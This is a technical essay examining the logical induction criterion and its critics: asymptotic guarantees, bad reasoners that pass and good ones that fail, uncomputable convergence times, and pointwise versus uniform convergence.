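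The need to learn justifies a finite allowance for error, but it doesn't justify letting the size of that allowance depend on how badly the reasoner performs. A standard could limit the permitted losses in advance, so that a reasoner could recover from one bad day but not from 10<sup>100</sup> of them. The criterion sets no such limit, so it permits every finite run of mistakes.

### Whether asymptotic results are normal elsewhere

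The best-known exchange about this took place in a forum thread called *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, which Tarn Fletcher started by linking to a Tumblr essay. Its author, who gave his name as Rob, later joined the discussion. Vanessa Kosoy, who had written a paper applying similar ideas to forecasting, replied that the criticism mostly reduces to the complaint that all the results are asymptotic. She called this "not very useful criticism", because the same is true of half of theoretical computer science, including complexity theory and statistical learning theory. In her view, LIA proves that certain asymptotic goals are achievable and shouldn't be expected to be a practical algorithm.

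Statements about running time in complexity theory also permit any behaviour on finitely many inputs, yet programmers rely on them all the time and are usually right to. A program has a running time of order n² if there are constants *c* and n<sub>0</sub> such that it takes at most c·n² steps on every input of length *n* ≥ n<sub>0</sub>. A program could idle for 10<sup>100</sup> years on every input shorter than a trillion characters and still meet this definition, as long as it was fast enough on longer inputs.

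Programmers can do so because they normally know more than the definition requires. Insertion sort, which is how many people arrange a hand of cards, needs at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to sort *n* items. That is 45 comparisons for ten items and 499,500 for a thousand, and the formula holds for lists of any length. "Order n²" is shorthand for this result. It also gives a growth rate, so a programmer can predict that doubling a long list will roughly quadruple the worst-case time, and then test the prediction. When the hidden constants are enormous, as they are for some algorithms of purely theoretical interest, the shorthand is misleading and programmers ignore it.

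The logical induction criterion sets no rate, so it has no counterpart to the n². It is closer to a proof that a program eventually halts. Such a proof can be valuable and very hard to find, but it doesn't show that the program is fast enough to use. Rob explained in the thread that he called the definition "asymptotic" because it covers whether a trader can make an infinite profit but leaves out how quickly the market closes the gap. A commenter called Alex argued that the missing information cannot always be recovered, because no computable function gives the waiting time.

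Kosoy's other example, statistical learning theory, fits her argument less well than she suggests. She cites the theorem that choosing whichever hypothesis best fits the data will converge on the right answer if the class of hypotheses has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. But this theorem has a version for finite samples. If the dimension is *d*, then to come within ε of the best hypothesis's error rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have a number of examples proportional to

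$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A statistician with a fixed data set can therefore put a limit on the likely error today. But such limits are usually too loose to be informative for large neural networks, the case Kosoy had in mind. She notes that finding the best-fitting network is computationally intractable, that people instead use gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce the error), and that nobody knows why it works so well. She expects logical induction to have efficient variants that likewise work for a large natural class of problems. This may happen, but neural networks have a record of success on actual data, which a reasoner that merely satisfies the criterion lacks.

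Rob's own comparison was with finding a root of a function, a value at which the function equals zero. Newton's method starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it using the function's slope, and under suitable conditions it approaches the root quickly. Another method is to try every fraction in some arbitrary order. It will eventually try fractions as close to the root as anyone likes, so in a sense it also succeeds in the limit, but Rob says it is "just trolling you". Kosoy answered that this example is contrived and that convergence is trivial to prove there, whereas the existence of a logical inductor is hard to prove. Both points are fair defences of the theorem as mathematics, but they don't show that meeting the criterion makes a reasoner any better at a given time.

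Rob and Kosoy were closer on that question than the opening exchange suggests. Rob said he had never objected that the goals are impractical, only that they are too weak, and Kosoy agreed that the property is, in a relevant sense, too weak by itself. She valued it as a necessary step towards stronger results, and she expected the construction behind it to have better properties than the criterion requires. Rob accepted that the construction might lead to good algorithms, but said that learning it met the criterion would not change how optimistic he was about them. He gave the example of a version of LIA that stops considering new traders after some unimaginably large number. This version would lose the general guarantees, but nobody would live to see its prices differ from the original's. Kosoy replied that it would keep its guarantees against the traders already included. That is a reason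 to care about which traders a reasoner considers early, but the criterion places no constraint on their order.

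## Bad reasoners that pass and a good one that fails

The late-starting reasoner passes because it eventually stops making mistakes. Some reasoners that never stop making mistakes also pass, while others fail.

One respectable-looking reasoner fails the standard. It prices every sentence at $0 until the deductive process publishes it, and at $1 from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this method because it ends up giving probability 1 to all the provable sentences and to nothing else. But suppose that a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and that no general proof of this exists. For each *n*, the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*" is still a theorem, because running the program proves it. A trader can buy a share in one of these sentences for $0, wait for the run to finish, collect $1, and repeat with the next sentence. Its winnings grow without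 limit, and it never risks any money.

To pass, a reasoner has to notice the pattern and price such sentences near $1 before the runs finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. If Hardy had given each new formula no credence until he had a proof, he would have failed.

### Errors that never stop

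LIA, the algorithm used to prove that the criterion can be met, makes small errors forever. Each day it predicts the orders of a single combined trader, which includes more and more of the efficient traders over time. It then searches for prices that limit this trader's gain on day *n* to 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, whichever world is the true one. The trader's total gain stays below $1, so it cannot exploit the market.

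LIA's search always leaves a little room around the ideal prices, so one could write a version that picks permitted prices for φ and ¬φ that do not add up to exactly $1 every day. This version would be inconsistent by design, but it would still pass.

This seems harmless because the errors soon become tiny, but they have to shrink oddly fast. Even a gap of 2<sup>−n</sup> on every day n is too large, because the trader who buys 2<sup>n</sup> pairs can exploit it. A permanent gap has to shrink faster than any efficient trader's orders can grow, so the permitted error depends on how large a number a trader can write down, which has little to do with how bad the beliefs are.

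Larger errors can continue forever only if traders cannot recognize them, and unpredictable timing alone does not hide them. Suppose a reasoner prices "1+1=2" at zero on an infinite, secret list of days, and at $1 on all others. A trader can place a standing order for 1 − *p* shares, where *p* is the day's price. Without knowing the list, it then buys one share on each day when the price is zero and none on the other days.

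The errors have to concern claims where a trader cannot tell whether the price is too high or too low, such as claims about remote digits of pi. A price of 10 cents for "this digit is a 7" is 90 cents too low about a tenth of the time, but presumably no efficient method can pick out those cases.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is assigned a digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. The digits are so far out that nobody can compute a block's digit until long after the block has passed. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, a logical inductor learns to give each sentence a probability of about 50%. If the block of a billion sentences then turns out to be true, at least nine tenths of the sentences up to the end of that block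 are true, though the inductor gave nearly all of them about 50%. Its record looks terrible, but the criterion seems right to pass it, because 50% was the right answer for anyone who could not compute the digits.

The criterion depends only on a reasoner's prices. Two reasoners might both price a bet on a remote digit of pi at 10 cents, one because it cannot compute the digit in time and the other because it ignores the digit it has computed. The second is a worse reasoner, but if their prices are always the same, either both pass or both fail.

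Some of LIA's own errors are also large. On any given day, it gives nonzero prices only to the finitely many sentences that its combined trader is trading. Every other sentence has a price of zero, and so does its negation. LIA therefore prices infinitely many simple truths at zero every day, though each of them eventually gets a nonzero price. LIA passes because every efficient trader eventually joins the combined trader, and from then on LIA takes that trader's orders into account.

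### Where polynomial time draws the line

Suppose an infinite sequence of claims looks random to every polynomial-time method, but a slower method can settle the *n*th claim in n<sup>log n</sup> steps (log base 2). A reasoner that always assigns each claim a probability equal to the average frequency of true claims in the sequence can meet the standard, even though a trader using the slower method would make unlimited profits by betting against it.

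The names "efficient" and "slow" are misleading here. A trader that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps on day n counts as efficient. On day 1,000 it needs 10<sup>300</sup> steps, while the "slow" method needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. The slow method takes fewer steps until day 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup> days, which is far longer than the age of the universe. Until then, the criterion protects only against the strategy that requires more computation.

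Complexity theorists accept the same oddity, partly because combining polynomials gives another polynomial. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly cite the convenient closure properties of polynomial time. For example, if a computer can efficiently write down the *n*th sentence of a sequence, it can also efficiently write down the n²-th. A theorem about the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* therefore also covers the price of the n²-th sentence on day *n*. A limit of, say, n² steps would not allow this. These properties make the theorems neater, but they give no reason to think that polynomial time marks the boundary of rationality.

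The construction needs only a way to list the traders and a way to list the provable sentences, so it would work with linear-time traders or with much slower ones. The choice of traders makes a large difference to the resulting beliefs, as the forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* illustrates. The post answers the researcher Sam Eisenstat's question of whether the average of two logical inductors is always a logical inductor.

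Its example starts with any logical inductor and the sentences χ<sub>n</sub>, where χ<sub>n</sub> is true if and only if this inductor prices it below 50 cents on day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these prices approach 50 cents, so closely that efficient traders cannot tell whether they will be above or below it. Let f(n) be the time it takes to compute the day-*n* price of χ<sub>n</sub>. One can build a second inductor in the same way as LIA, but with all traders that run in time polynomial in f(n). These include all the polynomial-time traders, so the second inductor also meets the criterion. Some of its traders have time to compute the first inductor's price and so find out whether χ<sub>n</sub> is true. The second inductor's price for χ<sub>n</sub> therefore approaches $1 when χ<sub>n</sub> is true and zero when it is false.

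Both reasoners pass, although on these sentences the first is always wrong by about 50 cents and the second by almost nothing. Their average prices the true sentences near 75 cents and the false ones near 25. A trader who buys when the price is above 50 cents and sells when it is below gains about 25 cents a share, and only has to compute its order. The average therefore fails, even though its price for every late χ<sub>n</sub> is closer to the truth than the first reasoner's.

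There is a case for this verdict, because the average does not use an answer that its own prices reveal and that a sensible reasoner would notice. But the verdict also means that a reasoner can go from passing to failing even though it has become more accurate about some sentences and no less consistent in the long run.

### Knowing the answers in advance

The criterion compares a reasoner's prices with the sentences a deductive process publishes, regardless of how the reasoner arrived at the prices. LIA works with any deductive process. One could also write a program that contains a copy of one particular process, such as the standard one for Peano arithmetic, and runs LIA on the copy without ever reading what the real process publishes. As long as the real process matched the copy, the program's prices would be the same as LIA's, so it would pass. If it were then connected to a different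 process, it would keep posting prices for the old one, because it cannot learn from what the new one publishes.

Foreknowledge can also make a reasoner fail. Suppose a reasoner can add and, from the first day, prices every true sum at $1 and every false sum at $0. Its prices for other sentences can be anything. On day *n*, a trader buys *n* shares in a false sum of more than *n* characters, which is too long to appear in anything the standard deductive process has published by then. The shares cost nothing, but the sum is still true in some plausible worlds, where the shares are worth *n* dollars.

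The trader's net worth is never below zero in any plausible world, and its highest plausible value rises without limit, so the trader meets the definition of exploiting the market. The reasoner therefore fails, although it has never been wrong about a sum and the trader will never collect any money. LIA prices almost every long sum at zero on any given day, whether the sum is true or false, but it still passes.

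Logical inductors also become confident about such sums before the process publishes them. But they cannot become completely certain of them all in advance, for much the same reason that they must keep some doubt about the consistency of arithmetic.

### Why no fixed set of beliefs can pass

The same feature of the definition leads to a more surprising result. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a forum post by Diffractor, shows that a reasoner whose prices never change always fails, however good those prices are.

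The proof uses a binary tree of sentences that the deductive process never settles. They can be read as claims about an unknown infinite string of 0s and 1s. The first level has two sentences, "the string starts with 0" and "the string starts with 1". The second level has four, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and level *m* has 2<sup>m</sup>. The process can prove that exactly one sentence on each level is true, but never which one.

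1. The prices on each level must add up to $1. Otherwise a trader could buy or sell one share of every sentence on that level each day, and make a riskless profit every time.
2. Level *m* has 2<sup>m</sup> sentences, so at least one of them costs no more than 2<sup>−m</sup> dollars.
3. A trader works through the whole tree, one sentence a day. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next sentence. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back, and its net worth never falls below −$1.
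4. Sooner or later the trader comes to the cheap sentence on level *m*, where its dollar buys at least 2<sup>m</sup> shares. In a plausible world where that sentence is true, its net worth is at least 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 dollars.
5. The levels go on forever, so the trader's plausible net worth has no upper limit, and it exploits the market.

On level 10, for instance, some sentence costs at most 1/1,024 of a dollar, and the trader is $1,023 ahead if that sentence is true. The trader doesn't have to identify the cheap sentence, because it tries them all. This strategy depends on constant prices. If prices moved, the trader might have to sell shares for less than it paid, and those losses could add up.

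For arithmetic, Diffractor built the tree from statements about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. A commenter pointed out that some branches are then contradictory, because if a stronger theory is consistent, so is any weaker theory it contains. The cheapest branch might be one of these impossible ones, where the trader's shares are worthless. The commenter suggested using self-referential sentences instead, which keep every branch possible.

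A logical inductor meets the criterion, and its beliefs converge to a perfectly consistent limit. A reasoner that somehow held those limiting beliefs from the first day would fail the criterion, because its beliefs would be a constant distribution.

The definition excludes the limiting beliefs because it requires a market to be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a computer can only approach the limit, without ever knowing how close it is. No computable constant distribution over arithmetic could be consistent, because no program can give 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. Simpler traders than Diffractor's can therefore exploit the computable ones. The puzzle remains, though, because Diffractor's trader would exploit the limiting beliefs even if the definition allowed uncomputable markets, and one would expect a standard of rationality to be met by the beliefs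 that its best reasoners approach.

### Two repairs and a weaker criterion

According to Diffractor, the problem arises because the criterion combines two demands. The first is that nobody can profit in every possible world, which is close to the classical Dutch book test. The second is that the reasoner must not price anything so low that a trader gets unlimited value in some possible world. The limiting beliefs meet only the first demand.

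The first proposed repair counts a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. Following the cheaper branch at every level of the tree at least halves the price each time and leads to a world where the trader's net worth has no upper limit, but the beliefs give that world probability zero. No program can generate this path, because a logical inductor gives positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list, so prices along a path that a program could generate would not fall to zero. Diffractor suggests that it may be unreasonable to demand protection in worlds that nobody could describe.

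This seems sensible, but deciding who has been exploited then requires a probability measure over worlds, whereas the classical argument was meant to derive the laws of probability from exploitation. It also isn't obvious which measure to use for a reasoner whose daily prices are still inconsistent.

The second proposed repair is to require that the trader's net worth tend to infinity in some world, not just reach ever higher peaks. Diffractor's trader does not meet this requirement. Even in its best world, its net worth is −$1 most of the time and only occasionally jumps to a large value, which the trader loses the next day when it sells.

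The same commenter argued that constant distributions are still exploitable after this repair, because another trader can keep its gains. This trader looks for sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, ... such that the price of "φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub> and ... and φ<sub>n</sub>" is at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars. It spends 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on the *n*th combined claim, which buys at least one share, and it spends no more than $1 in total. If all the sentences are true, every purchase is worth at least $1, so the trader's net worth grows forever without falling back. If it finds that one of its choices was too expensive, it sells the shares that depended on it, recovers its money because prices are constant, and tries another sentence. The commenter only sketched this argument, and expected the remaining step, making the strategy continuous, to be routine.

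In a later forum discussion, a researcher who had worked on the question described from memory a third approach, an unpublished "weak" version of logical induction that permits constant distributions. In this version, a trader has to actually make money, and accumulating cheap shares in ever less likely worlds doesn't count. The exact definition isn't public, so it is hard to tell how it handles the commenter's trader, which does get rich, but only in a single world with probability zero.

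The researcher also recalled a theorem, and credited Eisenstat with most of the work on its proof. A method is "universal" if, given any deductive process's output so far, it produces prices that meet the criterion for that process. According to the theorem, any method that is universal in the weak sense is also universal in the original sense. Weakening the criterion would then admit new reasoners only if they were tailored to a particular process. The researcher warned that the theorem might need further technical assumptions, and had not written it up when another participant later asked about it.

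If the theorem holds, the constant-distribution result is less troubling. No fixed set of beliefs could suit every deductive process, so a constant reasoner would fail the universal test because it cannot learn. The universal test also excludes the program that runs LIA on a private copy of one process. The researcher thought that Garrabrant and colleagues should have focused on the universal version from the start, which seems right if the criterion is meant to describe learning.

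### Whether the criterion is still minimal

The minimality argument's first premise is that a reasoner who fails the criterion can be drained of money. This is not quite a restatement of the definition, which also counts plausible winnings that the trader never collects. The reasoner that can add loses nothing to the trader who exploits it, so it has no reason to adjust its prices. It doesn't need unlimited computing power either, since adding is easy. The criterion, as Garrabrant and colleagues state it, is therefore not a necessary condition for good limited reasoning.

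A defender could fall back on the universal version. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that LIA treats sentences as meaningless labels and sees only reports such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". A reasoner in that position shouldn't be certain about sums, because the process might use "+" to mean something else and publish "2+2=5" tomorrow. The universal version correctly fails such a reasoner for being certain. But most reasoners that anyone wants to evaluate, whether people or computers, already know what "+" means, and it is hard to see their ability to add as an unfair advantage, let alone a defect.

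The universal version may therefore be a necessary condition for reasoners that have to learn everything from the deductive process, but this is a much narrower claim than the minimality argument was meant to establish. Even for a single process, the original criterion is not the weakest reasonable test of its kind. If the recollection of the unpublished work is accurate, the weak version requires less, and the researcher who described it saw no intuitive reason to prefer the original.

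## How long convergence can take

In any logical inductor, the price of every theorem eventually approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can determine, for sentences in general, the day by which the price will be within, say, a cent of $1 and stay there. Their proof covers every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, or over any other theory that can represent what computer programs do, so replacing LIA with a better algorithm would not help.

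### Why no program can supply the date

Suppose there were a program *w* that takes any sentence φ and any tolerance ε and returns a day w(φ, ε) such that, if φ is a theorem, ℙ<sub>n</sub>(φ) > 1 − ε on every later day *n*. If φ is not a theorem, *w* can return any day, but it must return one, because the person running it usually doesn't know yet whether φ is a theorem.

Now take any sentence φ and run two searches side by side.

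1. The first search goes through all possible proofs. If it finds a proof of φ, the answer is "theorem".
2. The second search looks for a broken promise. It goes through all pairs of whole numbers *b* and *n*, looking for a day *n* after day w(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. A computer can check each pair, since both *w* and the prices are computable. If the search finds such a pair, the answer is "not a theorem".
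3. If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds. The second never does, because *w* keeps its promise for theorems.
4. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds. But the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. If it settles at 97 cents, for instance, it eventually stays below 98 cents, and the second search succeeds with *b* = 50.

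The two searches together would therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for arithmetic, so *w* cannot exist.

The proof uses only one part of the betting framework, which is that prices are computable and approach $1 for theorems but not for other sentences. A reasoner that prices each sentence at $0 until its proof appears, and at $1 from then on, also meets this condition, although it fails the criterion. Its waiting times are the times at which proofs appear, and these are uncomputable too, because some short theorems have enormously long shortest proofs. Waiting times are uncomputable because arithmetic is undecidable, and this holds for any computable reasoner that ends up certain of exactly the theorems.

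### Alex's objection

In the forum thread where Rob and Kosoy debated asymptotic results, the commenter Alex argued that uncomputability undermines Kosoy's comparison with complexity theory. Alex held that an asymptotic result is encouraging for practice only if good finite results tend to accompany it in the cases of interest. An algorithm that takes on the order of n<sup>12</sup> steps is too slow to use, but it suggests that a practical one may be within reach. If a problem is known to have no polynomial-time solution, though, nobody would treat an exponential-time algorithm as a sign that it can be solved efficiently in practice. Alex thought logical induction was roughly like the second case, except that its bound is not even computable.

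Alex's own proof of uncomputability is a little different. Suppose a program could compute how long to run a logical inductor to get within 25 cents of a sentence's limiting price. One could then run the inductor for that long and list the sentence if its price was above 50 cents. Every theorem would be on the list, since its price would be at least 75 cents, and no refutable sentence would be. But no program can separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, so the supposed program can't exist. The proof doesn't use non-dogmatism, so it also covers reasoners that become certain of some unprovable sentences.

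Alex also compared logical induction to a randomized algorithm that gives the right answer only slightly more than half the time. A majority vote over enough runs will almost certainly be right, but if the algorithm's edge over a coin toss is one in a million, this takes on the order of a trillion runs. Similarly, an efficient approximation to logical induction might compute each day's prices quickly but never run for enough days for the prices to become accurate.

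The objection seems too strong in one respect, because the lack of a general bound doesn't show that typical cases are slow. Programs that search for proofs have no computable time limit either, but mathematicians find them useful because many of the theorems they care about have proofs of manageable length.

However, a proof search has an advantage over a logical inductor, which is that the user can stop once it finds a proof. A logical inductor's price of 97 cents might rise to $1, stay at 97 cents forever, or fall to zero when a refutation turns up. Someone who reads the price on a given day can't tell which will happen, and no program can compute how many more days they would have to wait to find out.

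### Bounds for some theorems

The proposition rules out a single program that gives a bound for every theorem, but it allows bounds for narrower families. For one sentence and one tolerance, some fixed number of days is always enough, and a program could print that number, although it's possible that nobody knows what it is.

The contradiction does not arise for families in which a program can determine which sentences are theorems. True sums are one such family. A much larger one consists of all the provable statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication.

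Some logical inductors even have computable dates for all such families. One is a version of LIA that fixes the price of each sentence at exactly $1 from the day the deductive process publishes it, and searches for the remaining prices as before. A share in a published sentence is worth exactly its price in every plausible world, so traders gain nothing by trading it, and the proof that LIA meets the criterion still works. For a true sum, one can calculate a day by which the standard process will have published it, and its price is $1 from then on.

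These dates are not very useful, because they are just the dates of the proofs. A reasoner that waited for proofs would do equally well on these sentences. Probabilities are useful mainly before a proof exists, so the important question is how soon they become accurate during that period.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Some of the main theorems in the 2016 paper are about this period. Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, ... be theorems that are easy to write down but increasingly hard to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sequence in which the first proof takes 1 day, the second 10 days and the third 100 days. If this continues, the proof of φ<sub>n</sub> arrives on day 10<sup>n−1</sup>. A theorem called provability induction implies that the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day *n* nonetheless approaches $1 as *n* grows. If the inductor has learned the pattern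 by day 20, it prices φ<sub>20</sub> near $1 that day, although the proof doesn't arrive until day 10<sup>19</sup>.

A second theorem, persistence of knowledge, shows that the inductor keeps what it has learned. If the limiting prices of the sentences follow an efficiently computable pattern, then for large *n* the price of φ<sub>n</sub> stays close to that pattern from day *n* onwards.

A third, preemptive learning, also applies when the pattern of limiting prices is too hard to compute. Let h<sub>n</sub> be the highest price that φ<sub>n</sub> will reach on day *n* or later (strictly, the supremum of those prices). One half of the theorem is

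$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} h_n=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n).$$

Suppose every φ<sub>n</sub> is a claim about a remote digit of pi, and that its price will eventually reach at least 10 cents, even if the claim is later refuted. Then for large *n*, its price is already at least about 10 cents on day *n*. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly profit by buying on day *n* and selling after the rise. Roughly, if the inductor ever applies a pattern to these sentences, it already does so by day *n*.

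Alex acknowledged that these results give a subtler sense in which one can take the prices seriously before they are close to their limits. But each result again guarantees only that the pattern will hold eventually. The definition of learning in a timely manner sets no limit on the day *N* after which the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day *n* must stay within ε of the right value.

To make Alex's point precise, suppose every sentence in the sequence is the same theorem φ. This sequence is easy to write down, and learning it in a timely manner means that the price of φ stays within ε of $1 after day *N*. So a program that could calculate *N* for any such sequence would be the program *w*, which cannot exist. Provability induction guarantees an ever-growing lead over the proofs, but nobody can calculate in general when the lead begins.

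The proof of provability induction gives some idea of how slow learning could be. It uses a trader that buys a share of φ<sub>n</sub> on day *n* if the price is too low, waits for the proof, and then looks for another underpriced share. Suppose the price is always 90 cents. The trader buys a share of φ<sub>2</sub> on day 2 and gains 10 cents when the proof arrives on day 10. It then buys a share of φ<sub>10</sub>, whose proof arrives on day 10<sup>9</sup>, more than two million years later. It then buys a share of the billionth sentence, whose proof arrives on day 10<sup>999,999,999</sup>.

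Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose this trader to make the proof easy, and that a cleverer one would profit faster. But any trader that relies on these proofs has few examples to learn from, because only ten of the sentences have been proved by day 10<sup>9</sup>. A human mathematician would have the same problem. When proofs arrive quickly, the inductor gets much more feedback. The uncomputability argument doesn't rule out fast learning in that case, but the criterion doesn't guarantee it.

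### Forecasting instead of logic

Kosoy replied that she and Alex cared about different applications, and that she was much more interested in forecasting than in formal logic. She agreed that people should work on convergence rates, but said that a single paper can cover only so much. She cited David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's classic paper on when people with different initial beliefs come to agree, which gives no rates either.

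The framework does extend to forecasting. The 2016 paper notes that its "sentences" could instead stand for the bits of a webcam picture, and the inductor would then learn to forecast what the camera shows. Such forecasts are settled on a known day, whereas settling a theorem may require a proof of unknown length, so the proof that *w* cannot exist doesn't carry over directly. Even so, another participant in the thread called Kosoy's reply a non sequitur, arguing that slow convergence matters even more for forecasting.

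A similar uncomputability result holds for forecasting. Suppose a forecaster sees one binary digit a day and gives a probability that the next one will be a 1. If it eventually learns to predict every sequence that a program can generate, then when it sees only 0s, its forecasts must stay below 40% from some day *N*<sub>0</sub> onwards.

For any computer program, let the day's digit be 0 while the program is still running and 1 once it has stopped. Suppose we could calculate, from this description, a day *N* after which every forecast is within 40 percentage points of the truth. If the program stopped after both *N*<sub>0</sub> and *N*, the forecaster would have seen only 0s until then and would give the first 1 a probability below 40%, an error of more than 60 points. That contradicts the choice of *N*, so the program must stop by the later of the two days or never stop. Running it until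 then would show which, so we could decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve.

Switching to forecasting therefore doesn't avoid uncomputable waiting times, but the example suggests that they may matter less than they seem to. The forecaster may do very well for years, make a few large errors when the program stops, and then do well again. Nobody can calculate the date of the last large error, but that date is different from the number of errors or how much loss they cause. A trader's total winnings can have a ceiling even when no such date can be computed.

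### What a day of LIA costs

The waiting times so far have been given in days, but a "day" in this framework is only a step in a sequence. How long each step takes in practice depends on the algorithm, and LIA is extremely slow.

LIA builds its combined trader on day *n* from the first *n* traders on a list of all efficient traders. Each entry on the list pairs a program with a polynomial time limit, and LIA runs the program until it finishes or reaches the limit. It scales back each trader's orders so the trader cannot exceed a fixed budget in any plausible world, which requires checking many combinations of true and false sentences. It then adds the orders together, with less weight on traders further down the list.

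Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. By this theorem, any continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point, which is a point the map doesn't move. The map here raises the price of whatever the trader is buying and lowers the price of whatever it is selling. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. But the theorem doesn't give the point's location, so LIA tries one list of prices after another until one is close enough.

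With only 100 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10<sup>200</sup> possible lists of prices. LIA may have to check each one against up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, combinations of true and false. It stops at the first list that works, so its running time depends on the order in which it tries them, which the definition doesn't specify. The order of the traders is also arbitrary, and it affects both the running time and how soon a useful trader starts to influence the prices. For these reasons, Garrabrant and colleagues describe LIA's running time as "underspecified", though elsewhere they call it "abysmal".

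In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant et al. (2016) expect a tradeoff between how long each day's calculation takes and how many days the prices need to converge, but they leave the details as an open problem. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, and David Krueger still listed this as a gap. They write that the theory does not provide "effective estimates of how much computation the reasoner will need for various tasks", and that it places no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do.

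Critch and Krueger wanted such estimates to predict which decisions are too hard for a given person or machine. They compare this to judging why a law student failed an exam. If the student reads slowly and has a poor memory, the cause is probably a lack of ability, but if the student is known to be quick, a lack of motivation is more likely. A theory that implies only that the student would pass eventually cannot help to distinguish the two. The uncomputability result means that no estimate could cover every theorem, but it does not rule out estimates for more limited tasks, which are what these predictions require.

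The 2016 paper suggests a more practical experiment, in which one chooses a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then uses gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. Whether this would work well was an open empirical question. A commenter in the forum thread who used logical induction in research doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like it. Finding fixed points is very hard when one can assume only continuity, and the algorithm would have to do it at every step.

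*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) later proposed a criterion that differs from logical induction and avoids the search for prices, since the agent doesn't have to price every sentence in a language. The agent faces a series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates the reward. Hypotheses also recommend options and promise rewards. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and can go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises. The agent's own estimates must also not be too high on average in the long run.

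The running time is much more reasonable. If each hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps at time *t*, some agent meets the criterion in on the order of g(t)·q(t) steps, where *q* can grow arbitrarily slowly but must grow without limit. The agent needs this extra factor because it has to consider more and more hypotheses over time.

But a fast agent may still need a very large number of decisions before it does well, as in Alex's comparison with the randomized algorithm. Oesterheld and colleagues also state their guarantees in the limit. If the binary digits of pi are unpredictable for the agent, it must converge to betting at even odds on remote digits, but they note that the agent "need not bet 50-50 'out-of-the-box'".

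## Convergence against each trader versus all traders at once

A very long wait might be acceptable if all of a logical inductor's good properties held at the same time afterwards. Rob, whose Tumblr essay started the forum thread, argued that the criterion gives no reason to expect that they ever will. His argument relies on the distinction between pointwise and uniform convergence.

### Settling one by one or all together

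For every number *x* from 0 up to, but not including, 1, the power x<sup>n</sup> shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, but it shrinks much more slowly for some numbers than for others.

| *x* | First *n* for which x<sup>n</sup> is below 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |
| 0.999999 | about 4.6 million |

Every number gets below 0.01 eventually, but there is no *n* by which they have all done so. When *n* is 1,000, the number 0.9993 has only shrunk to about 0.5, and for any larger *n* there is a number still closer to 1 that has only shrunk to 0.5. This is *pointwise* convergence, in which every item settles eventually, each in its own time. Convergence is *uniform* if one date serves for all of them. In symbols, the two differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

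$$\text{pointwise: } \forall x\,\forall \varepsilon\,\exists N\,\forall n\ge N:\; x^n<\varepsilon \qquad\quad \text{uniform: } \forall \varepsilon\,\exists N\,\forall x\,\forall n\ge N:\; x^n<\varepsilon$$

In the pointwise version *N* can depend on *x*, and in the uniform version it can't.

A smaller family may converge uniformly even if the whole family does not. For example, *n* = 44 is enough for every number up to 0.9. Any finite collection of numbers below 1 also has a common date, the latest of their individual dates.

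### The essayist's argument

In Rob's argument, traders take the place of the numbers *x*.

1. Each property that one would like a reasoner to have is linked to a trader who would get rich if the reasoner lacked it. For example, the proof that an inductor learns to price a given sequence of theorems within a cent of $1 uses a trader designed for that sequence and that tolerance.
2. The criterion guarantees that this trader's winnings are finite, so the weakness it feeds on must eventually close, at least to within the tolerance.
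3. Finite winnings are compatible with any closing date, however late.
4. There are infinitely many such traders. LIA admits them one by one, so on any given day all but finitely many have not yet affected its prices.
5. Someone who asks whether a chosen property holds on day *n* therefore cannot infer the answer from the fact that the reasoner is a logical inductor. The relevant trader may not have joined yet.

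Rob concluded that the framework "just isn't built for uniform convergence". Tarn Fletcher thought this was the essay's most interesting point and mentioned its example of preemptive learning. For each efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the preemptive learning theorem's guarantee holds to within a given tolerance after some day, but an infinite set of sequences may have no single day that works for all of them.

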